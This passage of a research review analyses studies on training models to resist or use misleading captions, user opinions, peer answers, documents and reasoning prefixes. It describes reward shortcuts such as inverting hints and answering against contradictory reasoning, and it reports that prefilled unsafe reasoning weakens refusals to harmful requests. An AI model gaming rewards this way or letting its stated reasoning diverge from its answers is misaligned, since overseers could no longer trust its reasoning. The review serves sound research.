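The fine-tuned models ignored the user's opinions rather than inverting them, and scored almost the same whatever the user thought. Inverting correct opinions would have pushed their scores far below the level without an opinion, since rejecting the right answer to a yes/no question leaves only the wrong one. Instead, the scores rose by 20 points and 1 point.

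Pi and colleagues attribute the stubbornness to a shortcut in which the model favours its original response over later corrections. That can't be the whole explanation, because in these tests the opinion came in the same message as the question, before the model had answered. The model seems to have learned to disregard opinions altogether. In Qwen2-VL, the share of wrong answers that a correct opinion corrected fell from 34% to 6%.

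The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the paper describes the fine-tuning data as misleading opinions only, but it doesn't make clear whether the models in the table were trained on such data or on a 30,000-example set that also contains correct opinions. Second, stubbornness can develop even when some of the training opinions are correct. The researchers built the larger set for their own method, in which the model describes the image and reasons about the opinion before answering. Without the reasoning step, this method corrected only 10% of wrong answers, compared with 29% for the full version.

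The other weakness is that the models learned by imitating supplied answers, whereas Zhao and colleagues were writing about reinforcement learning. When open models answer correctly despite a wrong caption, they mostly do so by ignoring it, so GRPO would probably strengthen that habit first. But on two-option questions, inverting the caption's answer earns more reward. If any attempts reasoned "the caption says no, so the answer is yes", inverting could overtake ignoring as training went on.

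### Misleading text that names no answer

Developers sometimes want a model to ignore text. *PerturboLLaVA* (2025) trains a vision model with incorrect hints only, to reduce hallucination, or describing things that are not in the image. The idea is that these errors come from relying on what is usually true. For example, a model trained on many mentions of yellow bananas may call a green one yellow.

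The researchers used GPT-4o to write plausible but misleading text for 160,000 image questions from the training data of LLaVA-1.5. They gave GPT-4o the image, the question and the answer. For example, a question about the colour of a green banana might follow a statement that bananas gradually turn yellow as they ripen. The model was trained to give the correct answer despite the misleading text, but never to produce that text.

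The banana sentence is true but doesn't describe the photograph. Denying that bananas turn yellow wouldn't reveal the colour of the one in the photograph, so training on misleading text of this kind rewards a model much more for ignoring the text than for inverting it. Zhao and colleagues likewise say the method effectively trains the model to ignore the added text, whereas they aim to have models reason about the conflict.

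The paper supports the method with a derivation, which in simplified notation splits the model's prediction into an image part and a text part:

$$p(x \mid I, m) \propto p(x \mid I)\,\frac{p(x \mid m)}{p(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the next token, $I$ the image and $m$ the misleading text. Suppose the image alone makes the correct answer, "green", 70% likely and "yellow" 30% likely, and the text triples the odds of "yellow". The model then answers "yellow" 56% of the time. The researchers assume that the text part stays fixed during training because the model's knowledge of language does not change. Under that assumption, the model can improve only by reading the image better. If training raises the probability of "green" from the image alone to 90%, the model answers correctly 75% of the time with the same misleading text.

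That assumption is doubtful, because the model could also learn to discount any text in that position, which would return "green" to 70% without the model reading images any better. The researchers report more accurate image descriptions and better results on general image benchmarks, so the training apparently did more than teach the model to skip a sentence. But better descriptions don't show what happens when the text before a question is correct and useful.

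### An earlier case of inversion

The best-documented case of inversion predates reasoning models and involves a different kind of cue. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) examines VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images. Its creators wanted to penalise models that rely on a question's opening words, for example by answering "yes" to most questions that begin "Is there a". They rearranged an existing dataset so that answers that were common after a given opening in training were rare in the test.

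This made the two distributions nearly the inverse of each other, and Teney and colleagues found that many published methods exploited the reversal. To show how easy this was, they built some deliberately worthless methods. One counts the training answers for each of 65 question openings, then draws answers at random with probabilities inversely proportional to those counts. If the training answers for some opening are 80% "no" and 20% "yes", the method answers "yes" 80% of the time, without using the image. It would be right on 68% of test questions if the test set exactly reversed those proportions, but on only 32% of questions like those in training. Another method takes a trained model and excludes its top-ranked answer. Simple methods like these beat the best published results on some types of question.

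Some of the published methods had the reversal built in. Others probably acquired it through tuning, because the benchmark had no official validation set and most researchers chose their settings by the test score. They also tended to miss the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions, because they usually checked for it by retraining the method on a more balanced dataset, where there was little to reverse. When Teney and colleagues tested models trained on VQA-CP without retraining them, accuracy on ordinary questions dropped significantly. Likewise, a model tested with incorrect hints needs to be tested with correct ones too, without retraining.

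The case supports the prediction of Zhao and colleagues only indirectly, because the opening words were a reliable guide in training and became misleading only in the test, and the researchers' choices largely introduced the inversion. It shows that selecting for accuracy can lead to inversion when a cue is reliably wrong. It doesn't show whether a model would find the same rule by itself from rewards on wrong hints.

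### Whether ignoring hints is good enough

A developer might accept a model that ignores hints, on the grounds that it doesn't need them if it can answer unaided. The MM-SY figures make it possible to estimate when this is reasonable. Suppose the user always suggests an answer, the suggestion is no more likely to be correct when the model is right than when it is wrong, and the model keeps a right answer when the user agrees with it. Its final accuracy would then be:

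| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 4.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 93.1% | 65.7% |
| DPO | 84.6% | 79.7% |

Of these three, the DPO version, which tends to ignore hints, is the most accurate when fewer than about 62% of hints are correct. The fine-tuned version is the most accurate between 62% and 90%, and the original model, which accepts almost every hint, is the most accurate above 90%. Ignoring hints is therefore sensible for a model that is given many misleading ones and is usually right on its own.

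Ignoring hints is a poor policy if users mainly offer them when they notice a mistake, because most hints then concern questions the model gets wrong. At 84% accuracy, the model gets 16% of questions wrong, and on those the DPO version accepts fewer than one correction in fifty. The policy also fails when a hint contains something the model cannot find out for itself, such as the date of a photograph or what lies outside the frame.

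Weaker models lose more when they are trained with incorrect hints only. In the tests by Pi and colleagues, a correct opinion raised the original Qwen2-VL's score by 178 points and the original LLaVA's, which was lower to begin with, by 425. After fine-tuning, a correct opinion added almost nothing to either score. The scores without any opinion also fell, by 93 and 122 points respectively, so the training reduced the ability that was supposed to make hints unnecessary.

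Training on incorrect hints alone won't teach a model to ignore hints on questions it can answer unaided while still using them on harder ones. Because every hint is wrong, the model never sees a question that it would fail alone but could answer by following the hint, so training rewards it for ignoring hints on hard questions too.

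## Mixing correct and incorrect captions in image tasks

If some training hints are correct, a model can also earn reward by accepting them. Zhao and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect hints in one GRPO run, using both captions and reasoning prefixes, and compared it with two runs that had no hints.

### The three training runs

All three runs started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. The researchers took 32,000 questions on spatial relations from SAT2, 15,000 on counting from Pixmo-Count and 2,100 on geometry from Geometry3K. They included geometry because correct answers there often depend on explicit reasoning, and they wanted to see whether training on such problems would keep the model's reasoning consistent with its answers.

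| Run | Spatial and counting questions | Geometry questions | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47,000 | none | none |
| With geometry | 47,000 | 2,100 | none |
| Mixed hints | 47,000 | 2,100 | on 40% of spatial and counting questions |

In the mixed run, spatial and counting questions could appear with a correct caption, a wrong caption, a correct reasoning prefix or a wrong reasoning prefix. Each had a 10% chance, and otherwise the question appeared unchanged. Geometry problems never had hints. Training made five passes through the data. If the hints were redrawn for each pass, only about 15% of the spatial and counting questions appeared with both a correct and a wrong caption.

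Qwen3 wrote each hint from the question and a supplied answer. Captions were one sentence long, while reasoning prefixes had a first sentence restating the question and a second leaning towards the answer. Because Qwen3 had no access to the photograph, a correct caption could give the number of chairs but not indicate where a half-hidden one was.

Each batch had 512 prompts, responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, and the learning rate was $10^{-6}$. Every run used groups of eight and the same reward for format and answer, so the reward did not depend on how the model treated the hint.

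This reward encourages the model to stop following hints much more strongly than it encourages the model to check them. Suppose the model answers 80% of questions correctly without a hint. On hinted questions, it would score 50% by following every hint, 80% by ignoring them and at least 90% by checking them perfectly. Since 40% of the spatial and counting questions carry hints, switching from following hints to ignoring them would raise its average accuracy across all of those questions by 12 points. Switching from ignoring hints to checking them perfectly would add about 4 more.

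### Accuracy over the course of training

Zhao and colleagues tested checkpoints from each run on five sets of spatial and counting questions and plotted the results. Both runs trained without hints lost a good deal of accuracy when the test questions had wrong captions. The mixed run was nearly as accurate with wrong captions as without any hint, and it lost little or no accuracy on unhinted questions. The geometry run is the fairest comparison for the mixed run, because the two differ only in the hints.

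The mixed run improved less on wrong reasoning prefixes than on wrong captions, although it trained on equal numbers of each. Accuracy rose steadily during training in all of these conditions, so some of the improvement probably came from the model getting better at the questions themselves.

The results also varied widely with the random seed, which affects, for example, question order and the sampling of attempts. The researchers caution that this variation sometimes outweighed the effect of the training data, but they do not quantify it. The recovery under wrong captions is large and has an obvious cause, so it would probably appear again with new seeds. The benefit of geometry problems for unhinted accuracy is less certain. It appeared on most test sets, but a lucky seed could raise accuracy on several sets at once.

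### Captions and reasoning prefixes

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have a strong tendency to continue whatever reasoning they are given, whereas they can disregard a caption as side information. The wording of the hints may add to this difference, because a prefix reads as though the model has already looked at the photograph, while a caption is somebody else's claim about it. In one test question, the prefix says that the image "clearly shows" a person in a yellow hat on the right. To reject it, the model must contradict what appears to be its own observation. Hao and colleagues found a similar effect of position, in which models treated an instruction in their own reasoning as their own decision.

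In models trained by other groups, prefixes were not always the stronger influence. In the box-drawing test, the researchers also tried a prefix in which the model says it will focus on an object on the wrong side of the picture. The table gives the relative drop in overlap with the correct box.

| Model | Wrong caption | Wrong prefix |
|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker | 6% | 22% |
| SpaceR | 39% | 80% |
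| Vision-R1 | 13% | 11% |
| Video-R1 | 52% | 19% |

VLAA-Thinker and SpaceR fit the explanation, but Vision-R1 was about equally affected by both kinds of hint, and Video-R1 was much more easily misled by captions. The extra difficulty of prefixes in the mixed run may therefore depend partly on how Qwen2.5-VL responds to them, and a different starting model could give another result.

Some of these models recovered from a wrong prefix. Vision-R1 received one that described a boat as far from some potted plants. It continued with "Wait, no, wait", alternated between two descriptions of the scene, raised the possibility that the opening was a mistake, and correctly answered that the boat and the plants were next to each other. Other corrections relied on general knowledge. For example, a model might reason that a kite usually flies high and is therefore unlikely to be lower than a volleyball.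 This can produce the right answer, but it checks the prefix against what is usually true instead of the photograph.

A model can also earn full reward without correcting a wrong prefix if it continues the false reasoning to its conclusion and then gives the right answer anyway, as SpaceR did with the yellow apples. Training on wrong prefixes could therefore raise accuracy by teaching the model to disregard its own reasoning.

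### Consistency and confidence

Consistency between reasoning and answers generally fell during training, even on questions without hints, and it fell in the mixed run too. Wrong prefixes cannot be the whole cause, because consistency also fell in the two runs without hints. A more general explanation is that the reward depends on the answer and the format, so rewarding a correct answer that follows contradictory reasoning reinforces the contradiction along with the rest of the attempt.

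With wrong captions, the mixed run did better on consistency than the other two runs, but the measure makes this result hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues plotted the share of all responses that were both correct and consistent, which rises when accuracy rises. For example, a model that answers 50% of questions correctly, with reasoning that matches 90% of those answers, scores 45%. A model that answers 75% correctly, with reasoning that matches 80% of those answers, scores 60%, even though its reasoning contradicts its correct answers at a higher rate. The researchers also found that consistency in the mixed run diverged from accuracy under wrong captions. Making the reward depend on consistency as well stopped this divergence, but combining that reward with mixed hints was unstable.

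The written reasoning still seems to matter for accuracy. When the researchers ended the reasoning section almost immediately, the trained checkpoints improved only modestly on the original model, and the improvement was not consistent during training. Most of the benefit of training thus appeared only when the model wrote out its reasoning. Perhaps the early descriptive steps help and the contradiction enters at the end. A model trained always to reason first may also perform worse when it has to answer directly, whatever its reasoning contributes.

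The model also became more certain of its answers. The entropy of its probabilities over the option letters fell in all three runs, and the mixed run had the lowest values both without hints and with wrong captions. Averaged over the test sets, the plotted entropy stays below 0.1 in those two conditions, below 0.2 with wrong prefixes, and below 0.5 with the reasoning cut short. If the researchers used natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 98% on one of two options.

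Low entropy under wrong captions could mean that the captions had stopped affecting the answer, but a model that had checked a caption and rejected it would also be confident. The measurements cover correct answers as well as incorrect ones, so they do not show how confident the model was when a caption misled it.

Falling entropy could affect what the model learns later in training, because it makes the attempts in a group more alike. If a model uses the caption in one attempt out of a hundred, only about 8% of groups of eight will include such an attempt. A model that learns early to ignore captions would then have few chances to learn that a correct one helps on a hard question.

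### Whether the model learned to check captions

The transcripts from the mixed run are the best evidence of what the model learned. In one example, it had to decide whether a lamp or some books were closer to a set of shelves, and the false caption put the books closer. The model first planned to consider the spatial arrangement. It placed the books on a table in the foreground, the shelves on the wall behind, and the lamp between them but nearer the shelves, then answered "lamp" without ever mentioning the caption.

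Zhao and colleagues call this "resetting", because the model starts with a neutral plan and describes the scene from scratch. They observed it at several checkpoints. It did not always work, and sometimes the new description only paraphrased the wrong caption.

*Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* has two more examples. In one, a false caption called the item between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates celery sticks. The model located the hummus and the chocolates, described orange, cylindrical items between them and answered "carrot sticks". In the other, the model received the wrong prefix about the yellow hat, rechecked the positions of the two people and concluded that the person with the hat was on the left.

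The carrot case is the most informative. The lamp question has two options and the hat question is yes or no, so the model could have answered both correctly by inverting the hint. In the carrot case, ruling out celery leaves every other food possible. Carrots are a good guess next to hummus, but the model also described their colour and shape, which suggests that it used the photograph.

The three transcripts don't show whether the model checks hints or ignores them. A model that ignores the caption would describe the scene and answer from its description, but a model that checks the caption could write the same thing and leave out the comparison. The caption may also influence the description. In the lamp transcript, the model repeats one detail from the false caption, that the books are in the foreground, which could have come from either the photograph or the caption.

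A test with correct captions would show whether the trained model checks captions or ignores them. It should use questions that the model usually gets wrong without a hint, because on easy questions it would give the same answers either way. The tester would pair each question with an empty caption, a correct one and a wrong one, sample each version many times, and count how often the model chooses the option named in the caption. The wrong captions should name an option that the model rarely chooses without a caption.

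| Response | Chooses the captioned option when it is correct | Chooses the captioned option when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | as often as with the empty caption | as often as with the empty caption |
| Defer when unsure | more often | more often |
| Check | more often | no more often |

The middle row matters because a model that defers to the caption only when unsure would also keep most of its accuracy when captions are wrong. Accuracy over a whole benchmark could easily hide this deference, since the model can answer most of the questions alone.

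Zhao and colleagues tested correct captions on models that other groups had trained, but their published results for the mixed run cover only wrong captions, questions without captions and questions with the reasoning cut short. They report no runs with a different share of correct captions. The experiment shows that training on a mixture can protect a model against wrong captions, but not that the correct captions contributed anything, because a run with only wrong captions might have reached the same accuracy on questions with wrong captions.

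### What supervised training on mixed text achieved

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing measurement with correct text, using supervised fine-tuning. The researchers tested vision-language models on image questions with three kinds of added text: matching text that supports the right answer, corrupted text that supports a wrong one, and irrelevant text taken from a random Wikipedia passage. GPT-4o wrote the matching and corrupted descriptions together and was told to give them a similar sentence structure. The researchers included matching text for much the same reason as Zhao and colleagues, to prevent a model from doing well by rejecting all text.

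They then fine-tuned two open models on 1,000 examples, split equally among five types: text alone, image questions without added text, and image questions with each of the three kinds of text. Half of the relevant descriptions were therefore correct, as in the mixed GRPO run. The table gives accuracy on general image questions. Its last two columns give estimates, calculated with the earlier formulas, of how often the model followed the text blindly.

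| Model | Training | No text | Correct text | Wrong text | Irrelevant text | Following, from correct text | Following, from wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Original | 79.5% | 92.3% | 28.7% | 79.4% | 63% | 64% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Fine-tuned | 77.5% | 87.6% | 71.3% | 77.3% | 45% | 8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Original | 85.5% | 92.8% | 50.8% | 83.7% | 50% | 41% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Fine-tuned | 84.2% | 87.0% | 82.7% | 84.0% | 18% | 2% |

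The two estimates for the original LLaVA-NeXT are almost identical, as expected if the model followed the text blindly. After fine-tuning, they are far apart. The model kept most of its gain from correct text and lost little from wrong text, so it had learned either to check the text or to rely on it mainly when unsure. If anything, the estimates from correct text are too low, because the descriptions were imperfect. Models that saw only a correct description answered between 84% and 90% of questions correctly.

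Qwen2-VL came closer to ignoring the text. After fine-tuning, wrong descriptions lowered its accuracy by only 1.5 points, but its gain from correct ones shrank from 7.3 points to 2.8. On three other sets of questions, about documents, mathematics and the brands of web pages, its average accuracy across the three kinds of text was within 1.4 points of its accuracy without text. Ignoring the text would produce this result, but so would gains and losses that cancel out. Qwen2-VL was the more accurate model to begin with and had less to gain from checking the text. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, but two models are too few to confirm it.

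Telling a model to focus on the image helped much less than fine-tuning. When the text was wrong, the instruction raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy from 28.7% to 34.3%, while fine-tuning raised it to 71.3%.

Deng and colleagues also found that LLaVA-NeXT tended to reject text indiscriminately when they removed the text-only examples from its training data and kept the total number of examples the same. Correct descriptions in the mixture were apparently not enough to keep the model using text. The researchers' explanation is that text-only examples preserve the model's core language abilities. These examples may also help because the model has only the text to answer from. The mixed GRPO run had no text-only examples.

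The training method could also matter. In supervised fine-tuning, every example includes the right answer as a target, so when a correct caption accompanies a question the model would get wrong, the update pushes the model towards the caption's answer. GRPO does this only if at least one attempt in the group is right and at least one is wrong. Fine-tuning results may therefore overstate how well GRPO would teach a model to accept correct captions.

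### Training against misleading instructions

An earlier project measured resistance and acceptance after a different kind of fine-tuning. Dang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, asked twelve open vision-language models a question, then repeated it with a statement that a particular option was the true answer. Across nine question sets, the models abandoned 65% of their right answers after a wrong statement and corrected 83% of their wrong answers after a correct one.

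The researchers then fine-tuned all twelve models using 2,000 questions that models were easily misled on. Half the questions included explicit statements about the answer, and half included implicit hints, such as a note that blue buses are rare in cities for a question about a blue bus. After training, the models were tested on SEED-Bench, which was not in the training data. Wrong statements changed only 7% of right answers to wrong ones, but correct statements fixed only 16% of wrong answers. The figures from before and after training come from different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the low rate of correction is clear.

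At these rates, an even mix of correct and wrong statements would help the tuned models only if their accuracy without the statements were below about 69%. Above that, the 7% of right answers they lose would outnumber the 16% of wrong answers they correct, and ignoring the statements would give higher accuracy.

Dang and colleagues define explicit instructions broadly enough to include correct ones, so their training data may have contained both correct and incorrect instructions. If it did, the mixture did not keep the models from resisting correction. If all the instructions were wrong, the result matches other researchers' finding that models resist correction after training on wrong hints alone.

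Resistance also seems to depend partly on the kind of hint used in training. Training on explicit wrong statements alone did little to protect the models against implicit hints. After training on both kinds, explicit statements overturned about 7% of right answers on a benchmark of especially misleading questions, while implicit hints still overturned about 33%.

The mixed GRPO run may have the same limitation. Its training and test captions were both short declarative sentences about the answer, often beginning "This is an image where". A model could do well on the test by learning to ignore sentences of that form. A fairer test of the chairs question would word the false claim differently, for example as a remark that dining rooms like this one usually have five chairs.

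## Mixing reliable and unreliable text in language tasks

In a language task, a model can check added text only against the question, its own knowledge, a calculation or other text, whereas a model given a false caption can compare it with the photograph. Researchers have trained language models on four kinds of added text of varying reliability: user opinions, other players' quiz answers, retrieved documents and reasoning prefixes. These cases differ in whether anything in the prompt helps the model tell reliable text from unreliable text.

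### User opinions drawn at random

The earliest of these experiments predates reasoning models. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to give whatever answer a user favours. They turned 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that the sentence "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each prompt, a user who says they are a professor agrees or disagrees with the claim, then asks whether the model agrees. The researchers chose at random whether the claim was true and, separately, whether the user agreed with it. They then fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on the correct answers, mixing five parts of this data with one part ordinary instruction data.

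There are two possible answers and the user is right half the time, so the user's accuracy is at the neutral point $1/K$ and their opinion carries no information. Training on such data teaches a model to ignore the opinion, because any response to it increases the average error. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, and the user's opinion shifts its log-odds by 1. The probability of the right answer rises to 96% when the user is right and falls to 77% when the user is wrong. Fine-tuning minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which averages 0.15 with the shift and 0.11 without it. Inverting the opinion gives the same average as following it. Checking the opinion doesn't help either, because the model would have to answer the original question to know whether the opinion is true.

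Wei and colleagues also removed every claim that the model had misjudged when it wasn't given a user's opinion. They argue that a model that doesn't know the truth cannot learn that the truth is independent of the user's opinion, and may learn to answer at random instead. One 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically without this filter and came close to perfect accuracy with it. But the filter also means that the model never sees an example in which a correct opinion fixes its mistake.

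The main test used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt included no opinion, all but the smallest model rejected these almost every time. When a supposed mathematics professor endorsed the sum, the models tended to switch to agreeing. After training, the larger models rejected nearly all the sums despite the professor's endorsement, but the smallest model always accepted them. On questions with no right answer, such as political ones, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10% less often after training.

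Wei and colleagues did not test whether the models would still agree with a correct sum, because the models could not reliably recognise correct sums even when the prompt contained no opinion. They varied how much of the training data was synthetic, but not how often the user was right. They found that 16% synthetic data was enough to change the larger models' behaviour on the false sums.

### The same reasoning with and without a suggestion

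Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained a model to disregard suggestions without using correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo first answered multiple-choice questions with no suggestion. The researchers then added a sentence to each prompt in which the user suggests an option, and fine-tuned the model to give the same response as before, even when that response was wrong and the suggestion was right.

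The suggested option was drawn at random so that it would be uncorrelated with the target answer. The two could have been correlated even though the target was written without the suggestion, because GPT-3.5 answered 91% of the questions in one training set correctly. If every suggestion had been right, it would have matched the target answer 91% of the time, and the model could have learned to follow suggestions. If every suggestion had been wrong, it would have matched at most 9% of the time, which would have encouraged the model to avoid them. A suggestion drawn at random from four options matches a quarter of the time, regardless of GPT-3.5's accuracy.

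The training data contained 10,000 of these examples and 10,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. For "Are you sure?", it shows how often the model abandoned a right answer. The control had the same amount of extra training on its own answers, but without suggestions.

| Influence | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
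|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Average of eight influences not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The training reduced the effect of several influences the model had not seen, but it did little against an argument for a wrong answer. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model copies flawed steps from the argument, whereas most other influences only draw it towards an option. Varying the wording of the suggestion also helped. Training with 64 paraphrases reduced the average effect of unseen influences by 37%, compared with 20% for a single version.

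After training, the model was 59.0% accurate with a wrong suggestion and 59.4% accurate without one. Before training, a wrong suggestion had lowered its accuracy from 61.7% to 48.0%. A model that ignored all suggestions would also show little change, and because every test suggestion was wrong, the results do not show how much good advice the trained model rejects. Accuracy on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, an indirect sign that the training did some harm.

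Chua and colleagues also reduced the share of consistency examples from half the training data to 2% of a larger set, with nearly the same effect on unseen influences. As in the sycophancy experiment, this changed how much of the training involved suggestions but not how often the suggestions were correct.

### Peers with a track record

A model might do better by using advice than by ignoring it if it knew who had been reliable. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) built KAIROS, a quiz that appears to provide this information. The model plays alongside three to six simulated peers. The prompt shows the model's and peers' answers from four earlier rounds, then a new question with the peers' answers to it.

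The researchers first recorded the model's answer to the new question without peers. They then gave each peer one of three behaviours at random:

| Behaviour | Peer's answer if the model was right | Peer's answer if the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The right answer | The model's wrong answer |
| Hard opposition | The most plausible wrong option | Another plausible wrong option |
| Easy opposition | The least plausible wrong option | The right answer |

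So on questions with more than two options, each peer is right a third of the time, whether or not the model was. A peer also agrees with the model a third of the time either way, so agreement isn't evidence that the model's answer is right. The peers are still slightly useful to a model that would otherwise guess, since a guess among four options is right only a quarter of the time.

The peers' track record can't help the model decide which peer to believe. Song and colleagues define trust as how often the peers agreed with the model in earlier rounds, not how often they were right. Their algorithm draws this trust level independently of the peers' behaviour on the new question and applies the same level to every peer in the prompt.

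The untrained models relied on peers' past agreement with them anyway. When peers proposed the least plausible wrong option, Qwen2.5-14B kept its correct answer 73.6% of the time if those peers had always disagreed with it before, but only 51.2% of the time if they had always agreed.

Song and colleagues used GRPO to train five models on 10,000 questions. In the versions compared here, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, and only some versions had peers in their training prompts. The table gives average accuracy on the benchmark's three sets of reasoning questions, first without peers and then with them.

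| Model | Untrained | GRPO without peers | GRPO with peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.0% → 41.9% | 64.9% → 54.6% | 64.4% → 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% → 45.7% | 81.2% → 65.9% | 73.8% → 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.1% → 52.9% | 84.5% → 71.9% | 82.7% → 76.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 34.1% → 32.5% | 50.6% → 42.1% | 44.8% → 44.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40.0% → 38.2% | 60.4% → 49.8% | 59.5% → 47.9% |

Training without peers greatly improved the models' accuracy when answering alone, but each model lost between 8 and 15 points when peers were present. Adding peers to training raised accuracy with peers present by 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 5 for Qwen2.5-14B, but had little effect on the smallest Qwen model and lowered Llama3.1-8B's accuracy by 2 points. Every model trained with peers was also somewhat less accurate alone than its counterpart trained without them.

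The untrained models lost little accuracy when peers were present, but they were less accurate to begin with. This helps explain why Song and colleagues draw conflicting conclusions about robustness, which they define as the relative change in accuracy when peers appear. In one place they conclude that training with peers keeps robustness close to the untrained level, and in another that it reduces robustness. On these reasoning questions, every model was more accurate with peers after training, but the drop caused by peers grew substantially for three of the five.

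To see whether a model uses peers selectively, Song and colleagues measure utility, the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and resistance, the share of right answers it keeps. Utility counts any correction, including one the model makes by working through the question again.

On average across models, GRPO increased utility and kept resistance within a point of the untrained level. This is consistent with selective use, but the increase may come more from better reasoning than from better judgement of peers. Qwen2.5-14B's utility rose from 13.9% to 16.7% against hard opposition from peers who had always agreed with it before. Peers that behave this way never give the right answer, so those corrections must have come from the model's own reasoning or from other peers.

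Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers had a different effect, lowering average resistance by 16 points and raising utility by 7. Qwen2.5-7B kept all its right answers when peers supported them, up from 81%. When peers offered the right answer, Llama3.2-3B corrected 94.5% of its mistakes, up from 44.1%. But the fine-tuned models handled plausible wrong answers poorly, sometimes worse than before training. A model that copied its peers would show the same pattern, so including bad advice in the training data was not enough to keep models from following them.

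### Documents that do or do not help

Retrieved documents can contain information the model doesn't know, so a model that ignores them all gains nothing from retrieval. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, an older open model, on questions with a mix of relevant and irrelevant documents. It compared this model with one version trained without documents and another trained with only top-ranked search results. The table shows the mixed version's average lead in percentage points, by which document the models received in the test.

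| Compared with | Top-ranked result | Low-ranked result | Random document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without documents | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Training on top-ranked results | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

The researchers conclude that the mixture is necessary for robustness and better performance. Their figures support the claim about robustness better, since the mixture's main advantage over training on top-ranked results appears with random documents. The mixture also has a small lead with top-ranked results, so learning to cope with useless documents did not make the model worse at using good ones.

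Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, also used supervised fine-tuning. They trained the model to answer a question using several documents while ignoring the distractors, which don't help to answer it. The target responses included reasoning and a word-for-word quotation of the relevant passage. A reader or a program can check that the quotation appears in the document, but this doesn't show that the passage is true. The method consistently improved results on questions about medicine, questions about programming interfaces, and questions that combine several facts.

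With reinforcement learning, researchers can reward the final answer and leave the model to work out how to use the documents. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models that can search several times before answering. During training, a second language model stood in for the search engine and wrote five short documents for each query. Changing one word in its prompt, from "useful" to "noisy", made it write worse documents. To teach this second model the difference, the researchers had collected real search results and used a language model to judge whether each contained enough information to answer the query. A noisy document therefore lacks enough information to answer the query, but it need not contain anything false.

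The proportion of noise rose during training. At step $i$ of $m$, the probability of noisy documents was

$$p_i = p_s + \frac{b^{\,i/m} - 1}{b - 1}\,(p_e - p_s)$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the starting and final probabilities and $b$ is normally 4. The curve rises slowly at first. If noise increased from 0% to 60%, for example, it would reach 20% halfway through training and about 37% after three quarters. The aim is to let the model learn how to search before it has to cope with poor results.

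The reward is twice the number of words shared by the model's answer and the correct one, divided by the total number of words in both. If the correct answer is "Beijing", the reply "Beijing, the capital of China" scores $2 \times 1/(5+1) = 0.33$, while "Beijing" alone scores 1. Sun and colleagues chose this reward because their earlier one encouraged long replies, which were more likely to include the right words. They also excluded the documents' text from the loss, so the model learned only from what it wrote.

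They compared the rising schedule with a constant 50% chance of noise, testing both with real Google searches. Average accuracy on seven sets of questions was:

| Model | Rising noise | Constant 50% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.5% | 32.6% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 36.1% | 34.8% |

Sun and colleagues credit the gradual increase in difficulty, but the schedules may also have differed in total noise. A schedule that starts at zero averages only about 39% of its final noise level over training, so even one that ended at 100% would expose the model to less noise overall than the constant setting. A fairer control would use the same average noise in random order. The differences are also small. Changing only the reinforcement learning algorithm moved Qwen2.5-3B's average by up to 1.8 points, about as much as changing the schedule.

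The test shows that models trained with simulated documents can use a real search engine, but it doesn't measure performance on good and bad documents separately. The training still gives the model a reason to tell them apart, because the model can search again when the results don't answer its query. A model that receives a bad caption or a wrong suggestion usually can't request another.

Training can also reward an attempt for luck. If one attempt at a question receives useful documents and another receives noisy ones, the first may succeed without better judgement. This can happen with GRPO or with REINFORCE, the simpler algorithm that Sun and colleagues mostly used.

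### Recovering from flawed reasoning

A reasoning prefix can be harder to reject than a document, because the model reads it as its own thinking. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on requests for harmful help. They took the first 200 words of reasoning by the least safe of five related models and made the other four continue from there. The average share of safe responses fell from 58% to 37%. Starting the four less safe models with reasoning from the safest one instead raised their average from 44% to 64%.

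Their training method, RECAP, uses only flawed prefixes. It pairs harmful requests with reasoning that leans towards helping, and harmless requests with reasoning that leans towards refusing. The model must continue the reasoning and is rewarded for its final response, so it earns a high reward only if it departs from the prefix's reasoning. The updates apply only to the text it writes after the prefix. A fraction $\alpha$ of the prompts has prefixes and the rest don't, so the model trains on a mixture of bad hints and no hints.

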